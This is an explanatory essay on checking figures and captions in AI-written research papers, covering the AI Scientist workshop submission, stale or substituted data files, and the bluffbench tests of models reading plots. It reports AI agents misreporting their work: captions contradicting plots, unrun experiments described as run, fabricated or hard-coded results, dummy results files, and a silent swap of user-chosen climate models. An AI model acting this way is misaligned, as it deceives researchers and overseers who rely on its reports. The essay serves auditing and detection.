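The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was part of ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and invited papers on negative results. Its organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers did no final review and could in theory still have rejected the paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a *Nature* paper on the same project.

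Nobody edited the manuscripts, but the team picked three of about forty generated ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best paper from each. The faults below therefore got past experts who were selecting for quality, and the papers they rejected may well contain more.

### The accepted paper

The accepted paper tests whether an extra training penalty helps a small neural network solve sums such as "3+4" in combinations it has not seen before, and concludes that the penalty doesn't help. The table compares five statements from the paper's captions with what the team saw in the plots.

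| Statement in the caption | What the plot showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The basic network's test accuracy reaches about 84% | A curve that ends near 40% | Contradicted |
| Validation accuracy falls as the sums use more operators | Validation loss, which rises | Not shown |
| Accuracy doesn't consistently improve with larger embeddings (the vectors that represent each symbol) | Accuracy that rises, then levels off | Contradicted |
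| Accuracy is similar with and without attention (a mechanism for weighing different parts of the input) | 100% with attention, about 85% without | Contradicted |
| Higher dropout rates didn't help | Only the best setting | Not shown |

The 84% is probably correct. Another figure with a similar setup reaches 84%, so Yamada and colleagues suspect that the first plot's horizontal axis stops before training ends.

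They consider the mix-up of loss and accuracy minor because a rising loss and a falling accuracy mean roughly the same thing. That is often true, but not always. The loss here was the average squared error, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true result. A network that is exactly right on three sums and wrong by 10 on the fourth has a loss of 25 and an accuracy of 75%, while a network that is wrong by 0.6 on all four has a loss of 0.36 and an accuracy of zero. Accuracy probably did fall in the experiment, but a plot of the loss can't establish that.

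Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The title inside the dropout plot gives all three dropout rates as 0.0, so the plot shows a network trained without dropout. This fits the caption's conclusion, since the best setting used no dropout, but the plot shows no other setting for comparison.

### The two rejected papers

One rejected paper studies how wrong labels in the training data affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The paper reports an accuracy of about 85% without wrong labels, but the plot shows 75%. It also reports that the calibration error reaches 0.35, while the plot peaks at 0.23 or 0.24. Finally, it claims that one kind of labelling error made calibration steadily worse, but in the plot the calibration error falls again once more than 40% of the labels are wrong.

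The same paper announces a test of two remedies, temperature scaling and label smoothing, but the figure it cites compares two network designs. It then discusses calibration errors that aren't in the figure and reports that temperature scaling "provided limited improvements". Yamada and colleagues found temperature scaling in the code, but the system had never used it. They think the writing model worked from the plans and the code, and wrote as if the experiment had been run.

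Three figures in this paper's appendix repeat plots from the main text. Some of the copies have a different vertical scale, which may be why the system's duplicate check missed them. According to the appendix, a set of calibration plots confirms the findings. The appendix omits them "due to space constraints", although the system had made such plots during the experiments.

The other rejected paper is about recognising crop pests in photographs. One caption attributes a network's erratic results to the difficulty of applying MedMNIST, a collection of medical images, to pest detection. But that experiment involved no pests; the system had taken a network trained on general photographs and trained it further on MedMNIST. Another caption says that low learning rates led to better generalisation (performance on new data), but the plot seemed to the team to show the opposite, with more overfitting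 at those rates.

### Captions that follow the conclusion

Yamada and colleagues commented beside the attention figure that its caption "seems to be strongly influenced by the conclusion in the main text". The plot showed a gain of about 15 percentage points, but the caption matched the paper's conclusion that such networks generalise poorly whatever one changes.

Other errors also support the papers' arguments. The statements about embeddings and dropout both support the idea that nothing helps. In the paper on wrong labels, giving the starting accuracy as 85% instead of 75% turns a 15-point fall into a 25-point one, and the inflated calibration error also makes the damage look worse. If the model had simply misread the plots, some of its errors should have weakened its argument.

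This bias is plausible given how the system wrote captions. The writing model was given the research idea and the workshop's theme, and it was prompted to report pitfalls and negative results, though also to describe the data accurately. It had access to the plots only through descriptions and code. Still, the team's remark is an impression from reading three papers. A proper test would have a second model caption each plot without the paper, then count how often the two captions disagree.

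### What the reruns add

Yamada and colleagues doubted the 100% accuracy, so they reran the attention experiment with the system's own code. They then made the task harder by replacing the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19.

| Network | Numbers 1 to 9 | Numbers 10 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 100% | 56% |
| Without attention | 85% | 0% |

The first column agrees with the plot, so the error was in the caption. Attention helped even more on the harder task, but the team concluded that the original task was too easy for the network with attention. Readers would therefore learn little from even an accurate caption ("attention raises test accuracy from 85% to 100%") about how the network handles anything beyond single-digit sums.

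The test data had a more serious problem. The paper describes the test set as 200 expressions "not seen during training", but the code draws two digits and an operator at random, which allows only 81 expressions per operator. The team generated the data ten times with two operators and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

The true overlap was probably much higher. With two operators there are 162 possible expressions, and the training set consists of 1,000 random draws. The chance that a given expression never comes up is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so almost every test expression should also be in the training set. The team may have gotten 57% by counting repeated test expressions once but dividing by all 200, since 200 random draws contain about 115 distinct expressions. Even with all four operators, about 95% of the test expressions would appear in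 training.

If so, the accuracy plots show how well the networks learned sums they had already practised, although the paper is about new sums. The harder task has the same weakness, since there are only 100 pairs of numbers per operator. An auditor who compared these plots with the stored results would find no discrepancy.

The code also computes a different penalty from the one in the paper. The paper describes a penalty on the network's hidden states, its internal summary of the expression so far, but the code applies it to the embeddings of neighbouring symbols. This pushes the vectors for "3" and "+" closer together, although the network needs to tell them apart. The curves labelled "compositional loss" therefore show correct values of a quantity that the paper never defines.

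### Why the reviews missed these faults

GPT-4o's review of each figure was the step most likely to catch a false caption. Its prompt began with the paper's abstract, followed by the caption and the passages about the figure. In the attention case, all of this text supported the wrong reading and only the image contradicted it. GPT-4o didn't receive the stored values, so it had to estimate the bar heights from the image. It may also have noticed some faults that the writing model then failed to fix. Yamada and colleagues don't publish GPT-4o's reviews, and for one of the duplicated figures they consider it possible either that GPT-4o missed the duplication or that the writing model failed to fix it.

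The system also has an automated reviewer that scores finished papers. According to codepointer's walk-through of the code, this reviewer receives the paper's content without the figure screenshots, so it can't notice when a caption contradicts a picture. Lu and colleagues tested how well a later version predicted conference decisions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. But it accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. These results don't measure how often it finds wrong captions.

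The two published workshop reviews of the accepted paper don't mention the captions. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 wrote that only one architecture had been tested, and wondered whether transformers, which rely on attention, would do better. A plot in the appendix already showed attention doing much better, but the caption contradicted this result. The reviewer may have skipped the appendix or trusted the caption. The other reviewer reported low confidence and asked for experiments on more tasks. Three of the five faults in the table are in the appendix, which reviewers often skim.

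Reviewers of the rejected papers came closer to finding the problems. One complained that the paper on wrong labels mentioned temperature scaling without making its effect clear, and another found the paper's images hard to interpret. The team found the rest by reading the figures closely and inspecting the code, which takes far longer than most workshop reviewers can spend on a paper.

### Later systems

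These papers date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones that wrote them. In the version Lu and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiment code and OpenAI's o3 criticises it. GPT-4o still reviews the plots and compares them with their captions, so the step that should have caught these faults still uses an older model. The automated reviewer gives higher scores to papers from newer models, and the average score now approaches the borderline for a workshop. Lu and colleagues still list duplicated figures among the system's common failures.

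*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system built on AI Scientist-v2 that starts from a published paper and its code. People prepare one script that runs the experiment and another that draws the plots, and the coding agent Claude Code then tries to improve on the published method. During the experiments, the only check on a plot is that its image file exists, which is weaker than GPT-4o's review.

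DeepReviewer, another automated reviewer, gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 for papers by AI Scientist-v2, but the higher score is not evidence that the captions became more accurate. Miyai and colleagues list interpreting results and detecting fabricated descriptions among the unsolved problems, along with the risk that a system learns to raise its review scores without doing better research.

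### Comparing a caption with its plot

An auditor should look at the plot before reading the caption, because a confident caption can lead them to see what it describes. It helps to cover the caption and write one sentence saying what the plot shows. For the attention figure, that sentence might be "attention reaches 100% and the basic network about 85%", which is hard to reconcile with "similar".

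Next, the auditor splits the caption into separate claims and asks three questions about each. Does the plot show the quantity the claim is about? Does it include every series or setting the claim compares? Do the values agree with the claim? The validation caption fails on the first question, the dropout caption on the second and the attention caption on the third. The first two questions are easy to forget because a caption can fail them without contradicting the plot.

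A caption that uses a vague word should back it with numbers. For "similar", it should give both the gap between the results and the variation between repeated runs, which is again the standard for judging the gap.

A script can write the factual part of a caption from the same data as the plot.

```python
last = df[df["epoch"] == df["epoch"].max()]
acc = last.groupby("model")["accuracy"].mean()
caption = (f"Final test accuracy: {acc['baseline']:.0%} without "
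           f"attention, {acc['attention']:.0%} with attention.")
```

The numbers then update whenever someone reruns the experiment. The author or a model can add an interpretation after them. A reader who sees 85% and 100% in one sentence is unlikely to accept "similar" in the next. As with automatic bar labels, this doesn't protect against a script that reads the wrong results file.

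## Plots drawn from outdated or substituted data files

A script that reads the wrong results file can produce a plot whose bars, labels and caption agree with each other but are all out of date. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent measures how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests. It sends 200 requests each to the plain model, the same model with a safety prompt, and a version with extra safety training. It saves the 600 replies in a raw log, `replies.jsonl`, and a scoring script writes the refusal rates to `results.json`.

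The scorer counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "can't" with a straight apostrophe. But the safety prompt has curly apostrophes, which the model copies in many of its replies, so the scorer misses refusals that use them. The agent fixes the bug, rescores the saved replies and writes the results to `results_v2.json`. It builds the paper's table from the new file, then reruns the plotting script, which still reads the old scores from `results.json`.

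| Version | Figure, from `results.json` | Table, from `results_v2.json` |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 62% | 63% |
| Safety prompt | 73% | 85% |
| Safety training | 76% | 77% |

The figure shows safety training 3 points ahead of the safety prompt, but the table shows it 8 points behind. Two of the three bars differ from the table by only a point, so a reader who checks one of those will probably think they misread the bar.

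The script runs without error because the old file still exists. The figure's date doesn't reveal the problem either, because the agent redrew the figure after the fix, making it newer than both results files. The order test and spot-reading against `results.json` both pass because the bars accurately show a stale file.

The auditor can rename the old `results.json` and rerun the plotting script. If the script stops with an error, it was reading that file. The auditor can also use the test for swapped legends, raising one value in a copy of the project's `results_v2.json` and redrawing the figure. If no bar moves, the script doesn't use that file. A script that picks the latest version automatically may choose the wrong file, because `results_v10.json` comes before `results_v2.json` in text order. The same sorting problem mislabels curves.

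### When loading fails

A model asked to make a script more robust may add a fallback that loads a cached copy of the data (one saved earlier to avoid repeating a slow step) when the main file is missing. If the agent then mistypes the path while updating it, the script produces a finished figure of old data instead of crashing, which would have led someone to fix the error.

Caches can also return the wrong data when nothing has failed. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four AI agent systems that their group built for Earth science data. One tool cached its downloads by variable, years and region, but not by month. When asked for all twelve months, it returned a file that covered only June to August, which became the observed baseline in a comparison of several climate models. If a place averages 18°C in those months and 9°C over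 the year, a model that gets the yearly average exactly right would look 9 degrees too cold. A developer noticed the gap, but nothing the agent read could have revealed it, because the tool's message about the cached file didn't mention months.

Another cache rounded each region's coordinates to one decimal place, so two nearby regions could share a file, and a request for the second returned the first region's data. In a third case, the requested date range ran past the present. The tool returned only the data available and cached it under the full date range, which made the gap permanent.

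In one project, a user selected ten climate models, including three fine-resolution ones chosen because they captured the region's mountains. In a later session, an agent replaced those three with coarser versions and presented the result as "the ten selected models". Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that the catalogue illustrates faults but can't show how often they happen.

### Invented and typed-in values

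People often write a plotting script before the results exist and test it on made-up numbers, which they later have to remove. An agent can also make up numbers when it can't get real ones. After downloads failed, some agents in the Earth science catalogue filled variables named like climate model output with random numbers. The group's code checker now blocks this pattern, and the group's tools may no longer fall back on synthetic data. A tool that can't reach its source must report a failure and name what is missing.

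Numbers typed in from earlier output are harder to spot because they were once correct. In the refusal example, the agent may have printed the three rates earlier in its session, and typing `rates = [62, 73, 76]` into the script is easier than loading the file. The figure will be wrong once a bug fix changes the rates. An auditor should be suspicious of any plotting script that opens no file. Some typed numbers are legitimate, such as a published human score drawn as a reference line, but each needs a comment that names its source.

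*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published physics results, documents a recent case of plots with hard-coded data. One task used DMRG, a method that simulates chains of interacting quantum particles by sweeping back and forth along the chain to refine its answer. The agent wrote what looked like a complete implementation, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up, and the scripts for the figures skipped the simulation. They drew exponential decay curves from decay constants typed into the code, although the instructions had forbidden hard-coded output. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude compared with the reference data that physicists had prepared.

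Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern in several tasks. When its simulation crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly, the agent produced output files from a formula or fixed values instead of finding the cause. They suggest that agents drift from their early instructions over a long session. The agents they tested date from early 2026, so the pattern may be rarer now.

An auditor can sometimes detect a curve drawn from a formula by dividing neighbouring values in the plotted array. In an exponential decay with evenly spaced points, each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, as in 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. If every ratio is 0.8 to eight digits, the curve probably came from a formula, because real simulations are rarely that regular. The test fails if the script adds random noise to the curve.

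*EXP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of research agents, describes a case in which the agent ran the evaluation scripts and then wrote dummy results files with hard-coded scores. A correct plotting script that read those files would still plot the hard-coded scores, so an auditor also has to trace the stored results back to the raw log.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was pooling the results of animal feeding studies. Its web tool reported that it could not read the numbers in one study's tables because the tables were images. The agent then made up group averages from an assumed baseline and used them to calculate effect sizes with confidence intervals. Comments in its code called this a reconstruction. Searching a script for words such as "assume", "reconstruct", "dummy" and "placeholder" takes about a minute and can reveal this kind of substitution.

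### Real numbers from the wrong run

Nobody seems to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent's plotting script read an outdated results file. Evidence about the numbers in agents' papers suggests that agents make this kind of mistake more often than they invent numbers. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check, which requires, among other things, that reported numbers trace back to the logs.

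*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined unsupported numbers in papers written by AI agents. The AI judge that graded the papers found numbers it couldn't trace in 38% of the relevant checks, but hard-coded values in only 1%. The researchers also labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and only six were missing from the files. The study covered text and tables, not plotted points, but a figure drawn from an outdated or substituted `results.json` has the same problem.

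Automatically searching the project for the reported value is an unreliable check. The search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, and it would accept the old refusal figure too, because 73% is in `results.json`. Claude Opus 5.5, given the best-matching entries from the files, did better but still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The auditor has to establish which run a value came from.

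### Variables that outlive their code

A Jupyter notebook is made of blocks of code, called cells, which a researcher can run one at a time and in any order. The cells share one memory, where a variable stays until other code replaces it or the session ends, even if the researcher has since edited or deleted the cell that created it.

Suppose the first cell of a five-cell notebook loads `results.json` and the last draws the figure. A researcher edits the first cell to load `results_v2.json` but reruns only the last. The saved notebook then contains code that loads the new file and a figure drawn from the old one, and someone who reviews only the code won't see the mismatch.

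Jupyter numbers cells in the order they ran, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that rerunning or removing cells leaves gaps in the numbers. In this example, the last cell changes from 5 to 6, so 5 is missing. But if the researcher edits the first cell and saves the notebook without running anything, the numbers still go from 1 to 5 even though the figure is just as old.

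Running a cell twice can also change the data. If a cell replaces a loss column with its exponential moving average, each run smooths the column again. With a weight of 0.9 on the previous value, the loss spike from 1.0 to 5.0 in the earlier smoothing example peaks at 1.4 after one run. After two runs, it peaks at 1.15, eight steps after the original spike, although the code shows only one smoothing step.

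In 2019, Pimentel and colleagues published a study of more than 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub, testing whether published notebooks still gave their saved results. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) reports that about 24% ran without an error and about 4% gave the same results, though other summaries round these figures differently. According to Hossain and Koop's *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the team later raised the share giving the same results from 4.9% to 15% by trying different cell orders. This suggests that about one notebook in ten contained results that its cells don't produce when run from top to bottom.

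The latest follow-up, *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026), reran 443 notebooks from an earlier collection of 27,271 linked to biomedical papers. It ran each project in a newly built container (an isolated software environment). Of the 443 notebooks, 59 ran without an error and 15 (3.4%) matched the original output in every cell. The most common errors were missing software modules (172 notebooks) and missing files (93). Most of the projects were simply the first 100 in the collection, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those of earlier studies. In a much smaller test, *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) found that two of 19 notebooks were fully reproducible and 11 failed for lack of data files.

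These studies show that outsiders can rarely regenerate a figure years later, so the author should regenerate it before publication, while the data and software are still available. The studies don't measure how many figures are wrong, because a notebook that crashes on a missing module may contain a correct figure, and a strict comparison counts a changed date as a failure.

### Regeneration, step by step

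The auditor starts by copying the project and sorting its files into raw and derived. In the refusal example, `replies.jsonl` is raw. Both results files and the figure are derived, as are any cached arrays and the output saved in notebooks. The auditor deletes every derived file from the copy. If no script in the project writes a results file, the auditor should find out who or what created it, because a dummy file like the one in *EXP-Bench* would also lack such a script.

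Deleting `results.json` before rerunning the plotting script is essential. Otherwise the script would redraw the same stale figure, and its match with the original would look like a confirmation.

The next step is to rebuild everything in a fresh process so that no variables survive from earlier work. For a notebook, this means restarting the session and running all cells from the top. A script that contains a full path such as `/home/ana/project/results.json` will read the original folder even when run from a copy, so the auditor can rename that folder during the test or run the copy on another machine. Caches outside the project also need clearing. For the same reason, Samuel and colleagues delete any existing container for a project before each run.

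The auditor then runs the scripts in order. The repaired scorer reads the 600 replies and writes `results_v2.json`, but the plotting script stops with an error because it still looks for `results.json`, which no longer exists. Once the auditor corrects the path, the script draws bars at 63%, 85% and 77%.

Auditors regenerate a plot from the raw log rather than rerunning the experiment because a chatbot may answer the same request differently the next day. Samuel and colleagues found random numbers, clock times or similar sources of variation in about a quarter of the notebooks they studied. Because the saved replies don't change, any difference between the old and new figures must come from the processing.

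It helps if a single command runs the whole pipeline. The agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) wrote one script that reproduced every result in its paper, although the rest of its code was scattered across many folders.

### Arrays first, images second

The auditor should compare the plotted numbers before comparing the pictures. This is easy if the original script saved the values it plotted, for example to a CSV file next to the figure.

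```python
old = np.loadtxt("published_bars.csv")
new = [bar.get_height() for bar in ax.patches]
print(len(old) == len(new) and np.allclose(old, new))
```

By default, `allclose` accepts relative differences of about one in 100,000, which allows for rounding. Figures that involve random simulation need a looser limit, and PRBench sets tolerances separately for each task. It also stores reference results as CSV files instead of images, because models that read values off images make errors such as misreading axis scales. If nobody saved the original values, the auditor has to rely on spot-reading.

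Even when the arrays match, the legend, axis labels or scale can be wrong, so the auditor still has to compare the two images side by side. The files will rarely be identical, even if nothing is wrong. Matplotlib writes its version number into PNG files and the creation date into PDFs, so two files can differ when every visible mark is the same. A new version of a plotting library can also change colours, fonts, figure size or tick marks, and a script that randomly shifts points sideways to reduce overlap will place them differently each time unless it fixes the seed.

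Image similarity scores don't solve the problem. Hossain and Koop reran a 2018 notebook in 2023, and its line chart had new colours, a different size, an added frame and no grid lines. The chart communicated the same results but scored only 0.666 out of 1. In another notebook, the stated number of days until Christmas changed from 118 to −1,793, but the text scored 0.977 because only a few characters differed. The old and new refusal charts differ visibly in one bar, so an image score would probably rate them as more alike than Hossain and Koop's harmless pair.

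An exact match between a regenerated paper and the original shows only where the numbers came from. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran each draft paper that an AI agent had written, and one regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original. The same review found that control tests with scrambled data had produced changes as large as the effect presented in the abstract, so the conclusion was still unsupported.

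### Keeping figures up to date

In the refusal example, the plotting script read old scores because the agent saved the new ones to `results_v2.json` instead of overwriting `results.json`. Overwriting the file and keeping its history in version control would have prevented the error. A build tool such as Make can enforce this practice. The author lists what each file depends on and the command that produces it.

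```make
results.json: replies.jsonl score.py
	python score.py replies.jsonl results.json

refusals.pdf: results.json plot.py
	python plot.py results.json refusals.pdf
```

Make compares the files' modification dates. Once the agent edits `score.py`, the script is newer than `results.json`, so the next `make refusals.pdf` rescores the replies and redraws the figure. But if the agent bypasses the rules and writes `results_v2.json` directly, Make does not track the new file. Dates can also be unreliable because copying a project may reset them. Some newer tools, such as DVC, compare file contents instead.

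Auditors can compare file contents using a fingerprint (or hash), a short string that a program calculates from every byte of a file. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely. A script can print the fingerprint in the corner of the figure, along with an identifier that the evaluation stored in the results file.

```python
raw = Path("results.json").read_bytes()
tag = hashlib.sha256(raw).hexdigest()[:8]
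run = json.loads(raw)["run_id"]
fig.text(0.99, 0.01, f"run {run}, data {tag}", ha="right", fontsize=6)
```

If the script that makes the table prints the same two items, a stale figure's string won't match the table's, and a reader can see this without knowing which file is correct. The strings do match when both scripts read the old file, so this check doesn't replace regenerating the figure. Authors can remove the line from the final version and keep it in the provenance record.

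A full provenance record also covers what the script did to the data. *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes plotting code for public datasets. The code saves the image and records the variables, transformations, filters, aggregations and row counts behind the chart. The system also uses this record when it writes a description of the chart.

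The system also has a model inspect each chart. It discarded about a third of 2,228 candidates because problems such as low contrast or unreadable axes remained after three rounds of corrections. Poličar and colleagues state that these inspections target readability and don't guarantee correct data, so someone has to read the record to check the data.

For the refusal figure, a useful record would be short:

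```text
input    replies.jsonl   sha256 5c1e77a0   600 rows
scorer   score.py        commit 9f3ab21
filter   none            0 rows dropped
plotted  3 bars          200 replies each
```

Recording the scorer's version would reveal the stale file, because the old figure's record would name the code from before the fix. Row counts alone would not, since both versions of the scorer read the same 600 replies. For the climate cache, row counts would have revealed the missing months, because the record would have shown 92 days of data per year where the request was for 365. The code version would not have helped there, since every request used the same code.

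## Whether models can check plots: the bluffbench tests

Catching the faults described in earlier sections takes many small checks, and handing them to another model is an easy way to save time. AI Scientist-v2 had an image reviewer for this, but false captions got past it. A model that checks plots must at least be able to report what a plot shows, even when the result is unexpected.

Simon Couch and Sara Altman built bluffbench to test this skill. Both work at Posit, which sells data-analysis software, including assistants that write plotting code and interpret the results. Posit (2026) wrote in a June newsletter that it deliberately makes its assistants less autonomous than many others on the market, so evidence that models misread plots supports its sales pitch. Couch and Altman have published the test and the transcripts of the models' answers, so outsiders can check their findings.

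### Horsepower in reverse

In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) started with mtcars, a well-known table of car data included with the programming language R. Before a model loaded the table, they secretly replaced each car's horsepower with the table's highest horsepower minus the car's own, so that a plot of fuel efficiency against horsepower sloped upward instead of downward. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw the plot and describe it. All three reported that efficiency falls as horsepower increases.

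The test had 11 altered versions of famous datasets like this one. Another 13 samples used invented data whose column names suggested a relationship that wasn't in the numbers. In one, study hours and exam scores for 75 students were essentially unrelated, except that those who studied 20 to 25 hours a week did extremely well. Each model tried each sample three times.

All three models scored below 10% on the altered famous datasets, so each got at most three of its 33 answers right. They did better on the invented data. All three noticed the cluster of high scores between 20 and 25 hours, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 also claimed that results improved slightly with more study. Couch and Altman put a model's chance of spotting such an anomaly at about 50/50, and they expect a typical data scientist to do better.

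A bug can have the same effect on a plot as secretly reversing a column, as the tests do artificially. If a script joins two tables wrongly or subtracts in the wrong order, the trend may flip, and a checker that describes the trend it expected rather than the one plotted will approve the incorrect figure.

### Why the models misread the plots

The models might simply have been bad at reading plots. Altman and Couch (2026) tested this in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* by giving three models plots of data with names such as `df`, `x` and `y`, which suggest no particular result. In one version the model wrote the plotting code itself, and in the other it saw only the image.

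| Model | Wrote the code | Saw only the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

The same models failed when a plot contradicted a familiar pattern. One dataset was altered so that larger diamonds were cheaper than smaller ones, and none of the models ever reported this. Claude Opus 4.5 described "a strong positive relationship" between size and price.

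Altman and Couch then tried several remedies. They first had the model write a memo describing only the visual elements, as if it knew nothing about the subject, before writing its interpretation. This raised accuracy on the invented datasets to 92%. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 time to reason in addition to the memo also helped on those datasets, but neither remedy helped on the famous ones.

The most informative remedy was a second copy of the same model. It received the plot without the conversation, ignored the axis labels and wrote a description for the first copy to use in its answer. These descriptions were fairly accurate, but the first copy usually questioned or ignored them. In the diamonds case, the second copy correctly described a falling trend, and the first still reported a rising one. Even when Altman and Couch placed the description inside the first copy's own reply, the first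 copy mostly kept its original interpretation.

This is good evidence that the difficulty was in combining the picture with prior knowledge, because the two copies had the same ability to read images and the one that knew less gave the better description. But Altman and Couch don't score the descriptions separately, so "fairly accurate" is their own judgement.

In a different failure, described in a footnote, Gemini 3 Pro often invented its own dataset and plotted that instead of the one it had been given. A checker that does this could confirm that a figure looks reasonable without opening the source data.

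### The jump in spring 2026

Scores then rose quickly, mostly within a couple of months. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33% for GPT-5.2, followed by 67% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 73% for Claude Fable 5, the best model, which still got about one answer in four wrong.

The newer models might have learned the test from their training data, because it was public. Posit's work on a successor, bluffbench2, makes this less likely. The developers hid reversed trends in longer and more realistic sessions, and Posit reports that these no longer fooled the models. They also let the model reverse the data itself, then secretly undid the change before it saw the plot. The models reliably remarked that the plot seemed to match the unaltered data. A model that had only memorised the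 original test would probably have failed this one.

Posit also found that its own product, Posit Assistant, scored higher on bluffbench than a minimal program running the same models. Posit was surprised and attributes the higher scores to some combination of the assistant's prompts. Nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison.

### Small artefacts and fitted lines

Posit designed bluffbench2, published in July 2026, around faults that occur in real data, because reversed trends had become too easy a test. The faults include stuck sensors, bad joins, swapped columns, mixed units, and repeated measurements that the analyst treats as independent. In one example, a plot of patients' cholesterol looks normal except for a few points that lie exactly on a straight line, because somebody filled in one study site's missing values from a formula. These faults arise when the data is loaded and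 selected, before the plot is drawn.

The model first does a few unrelated tasks, as in an ordinary working session, and then draws the plot with the artefact in it. It earns a full point for mentioning the artefact unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only after the user asks what it sees. The best scores were 16%, for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models noticed the artefact in at most 32% of the samples, which would be the rate if they had earned only half points.

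Posit attributes the low scores this time to the models' failure to see the artefacts, because they reliably mentioned the same artefacts once the developers made them slightly more obvious. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, consistently caught the suspicious points in an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, where they were denser. The half-point rule also supports this explanation, because a direct question should have brought out many more artefacts if the models had seen them but thought them not worth mentioning.

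In the transcripts, the models sometimes added a fitted line with a confidence band that nobody had asked for, and they seemed substantially less likely to notice the artefact when they did. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the models chose when to add a line. They may have added lines mostly to scatter plots, where the artefacts could have been harder to see anyway. But the finding fits the earlier results, since a fitted line leads the viewer to expect a particular pattern. It is easy to draw the bare points first and give the checker that version.

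### Misleading charts and sound ones

Bluffbench tests whether a model accurately reads a correctly drawn plot, while other studies test whether models can tell that a plot is drawn misleadingly. An early one, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025), analysed over 16,000 responses from ten models to eight misleading designs and found that the designs deceived most of the models.

The models have since become good at reading charts. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a modified version of a 53-question test designed for people. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 91% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 94%, and both beat the human results on 47 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%, partly because it wrote long explanations that the marking script misread.

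The researchers then showed the same models 2,855 misleading charts and 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading element. They gave the models a list of possible faults with definitions and asked them to name all that applied, or none. The misleading charts fell into 57 groups, each combining one fault with one chart type. The table shows the number of groups in which a model named only the right fault on at least half of the charts, and the number in which it missed the fault on at least half. It also shows the average number of wrongly named faults per chart.

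| Model | Groups mostly right | Groups mostly missed | Wrong faults per misleading chart | Wrong faults per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 | 17 | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 10 | 1.82 | 2.19 |

The models were better than average at finding faults visible on the page, such as missing legends or scales, overcrowded points, upside-down axes, entries in a strange order, and marks out of proportion to their numbers. All three did badly on cherry-picked data in line charts and on unsuitable aggregation in area, bar and line charts. These results make sense, because a chart of cherry-picked data can look normal, and recognising the problem requires knowing what the author left out.

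The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. Each model incorrectly reported about as many faults on the corrected charts as on the misleading ones. The totals count faults, not charts, so they don't show how many of the 285 corrected charts a model judged free of faults. Some of the alarms are also matters of taste. The most common was that an element was too small, and Seto and colleagues point out that this depends on the viewer and the display.

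Blasilli and Angelini measured their 16 models' false alarms on whole charts, using 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, half of them with misleading charts. They told the models in the prompt that the chart might or might not be misleading. Gemma 3, a small open model, called 99.7% of the charts misleading. GPT-5.4, the best performer, caught 86% of the misleading charts, but only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading, so it must have also flagged about two-thirds of the sound ones.

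A checker like this would be hard to use in a research group. Suppose 10 of a group's 100 figures have a fault, and the model performs as it did on the tweets. It would flag 9 of the faulty figures and 60 of the sound ones, so only about one warning in eight would be correct. People soon stop reading such warnings. The rates may well be lower for figures in research papers, which differ from political tweets, but a study that reports only the share of faults caught gives little evidence of whether a checker is useful.

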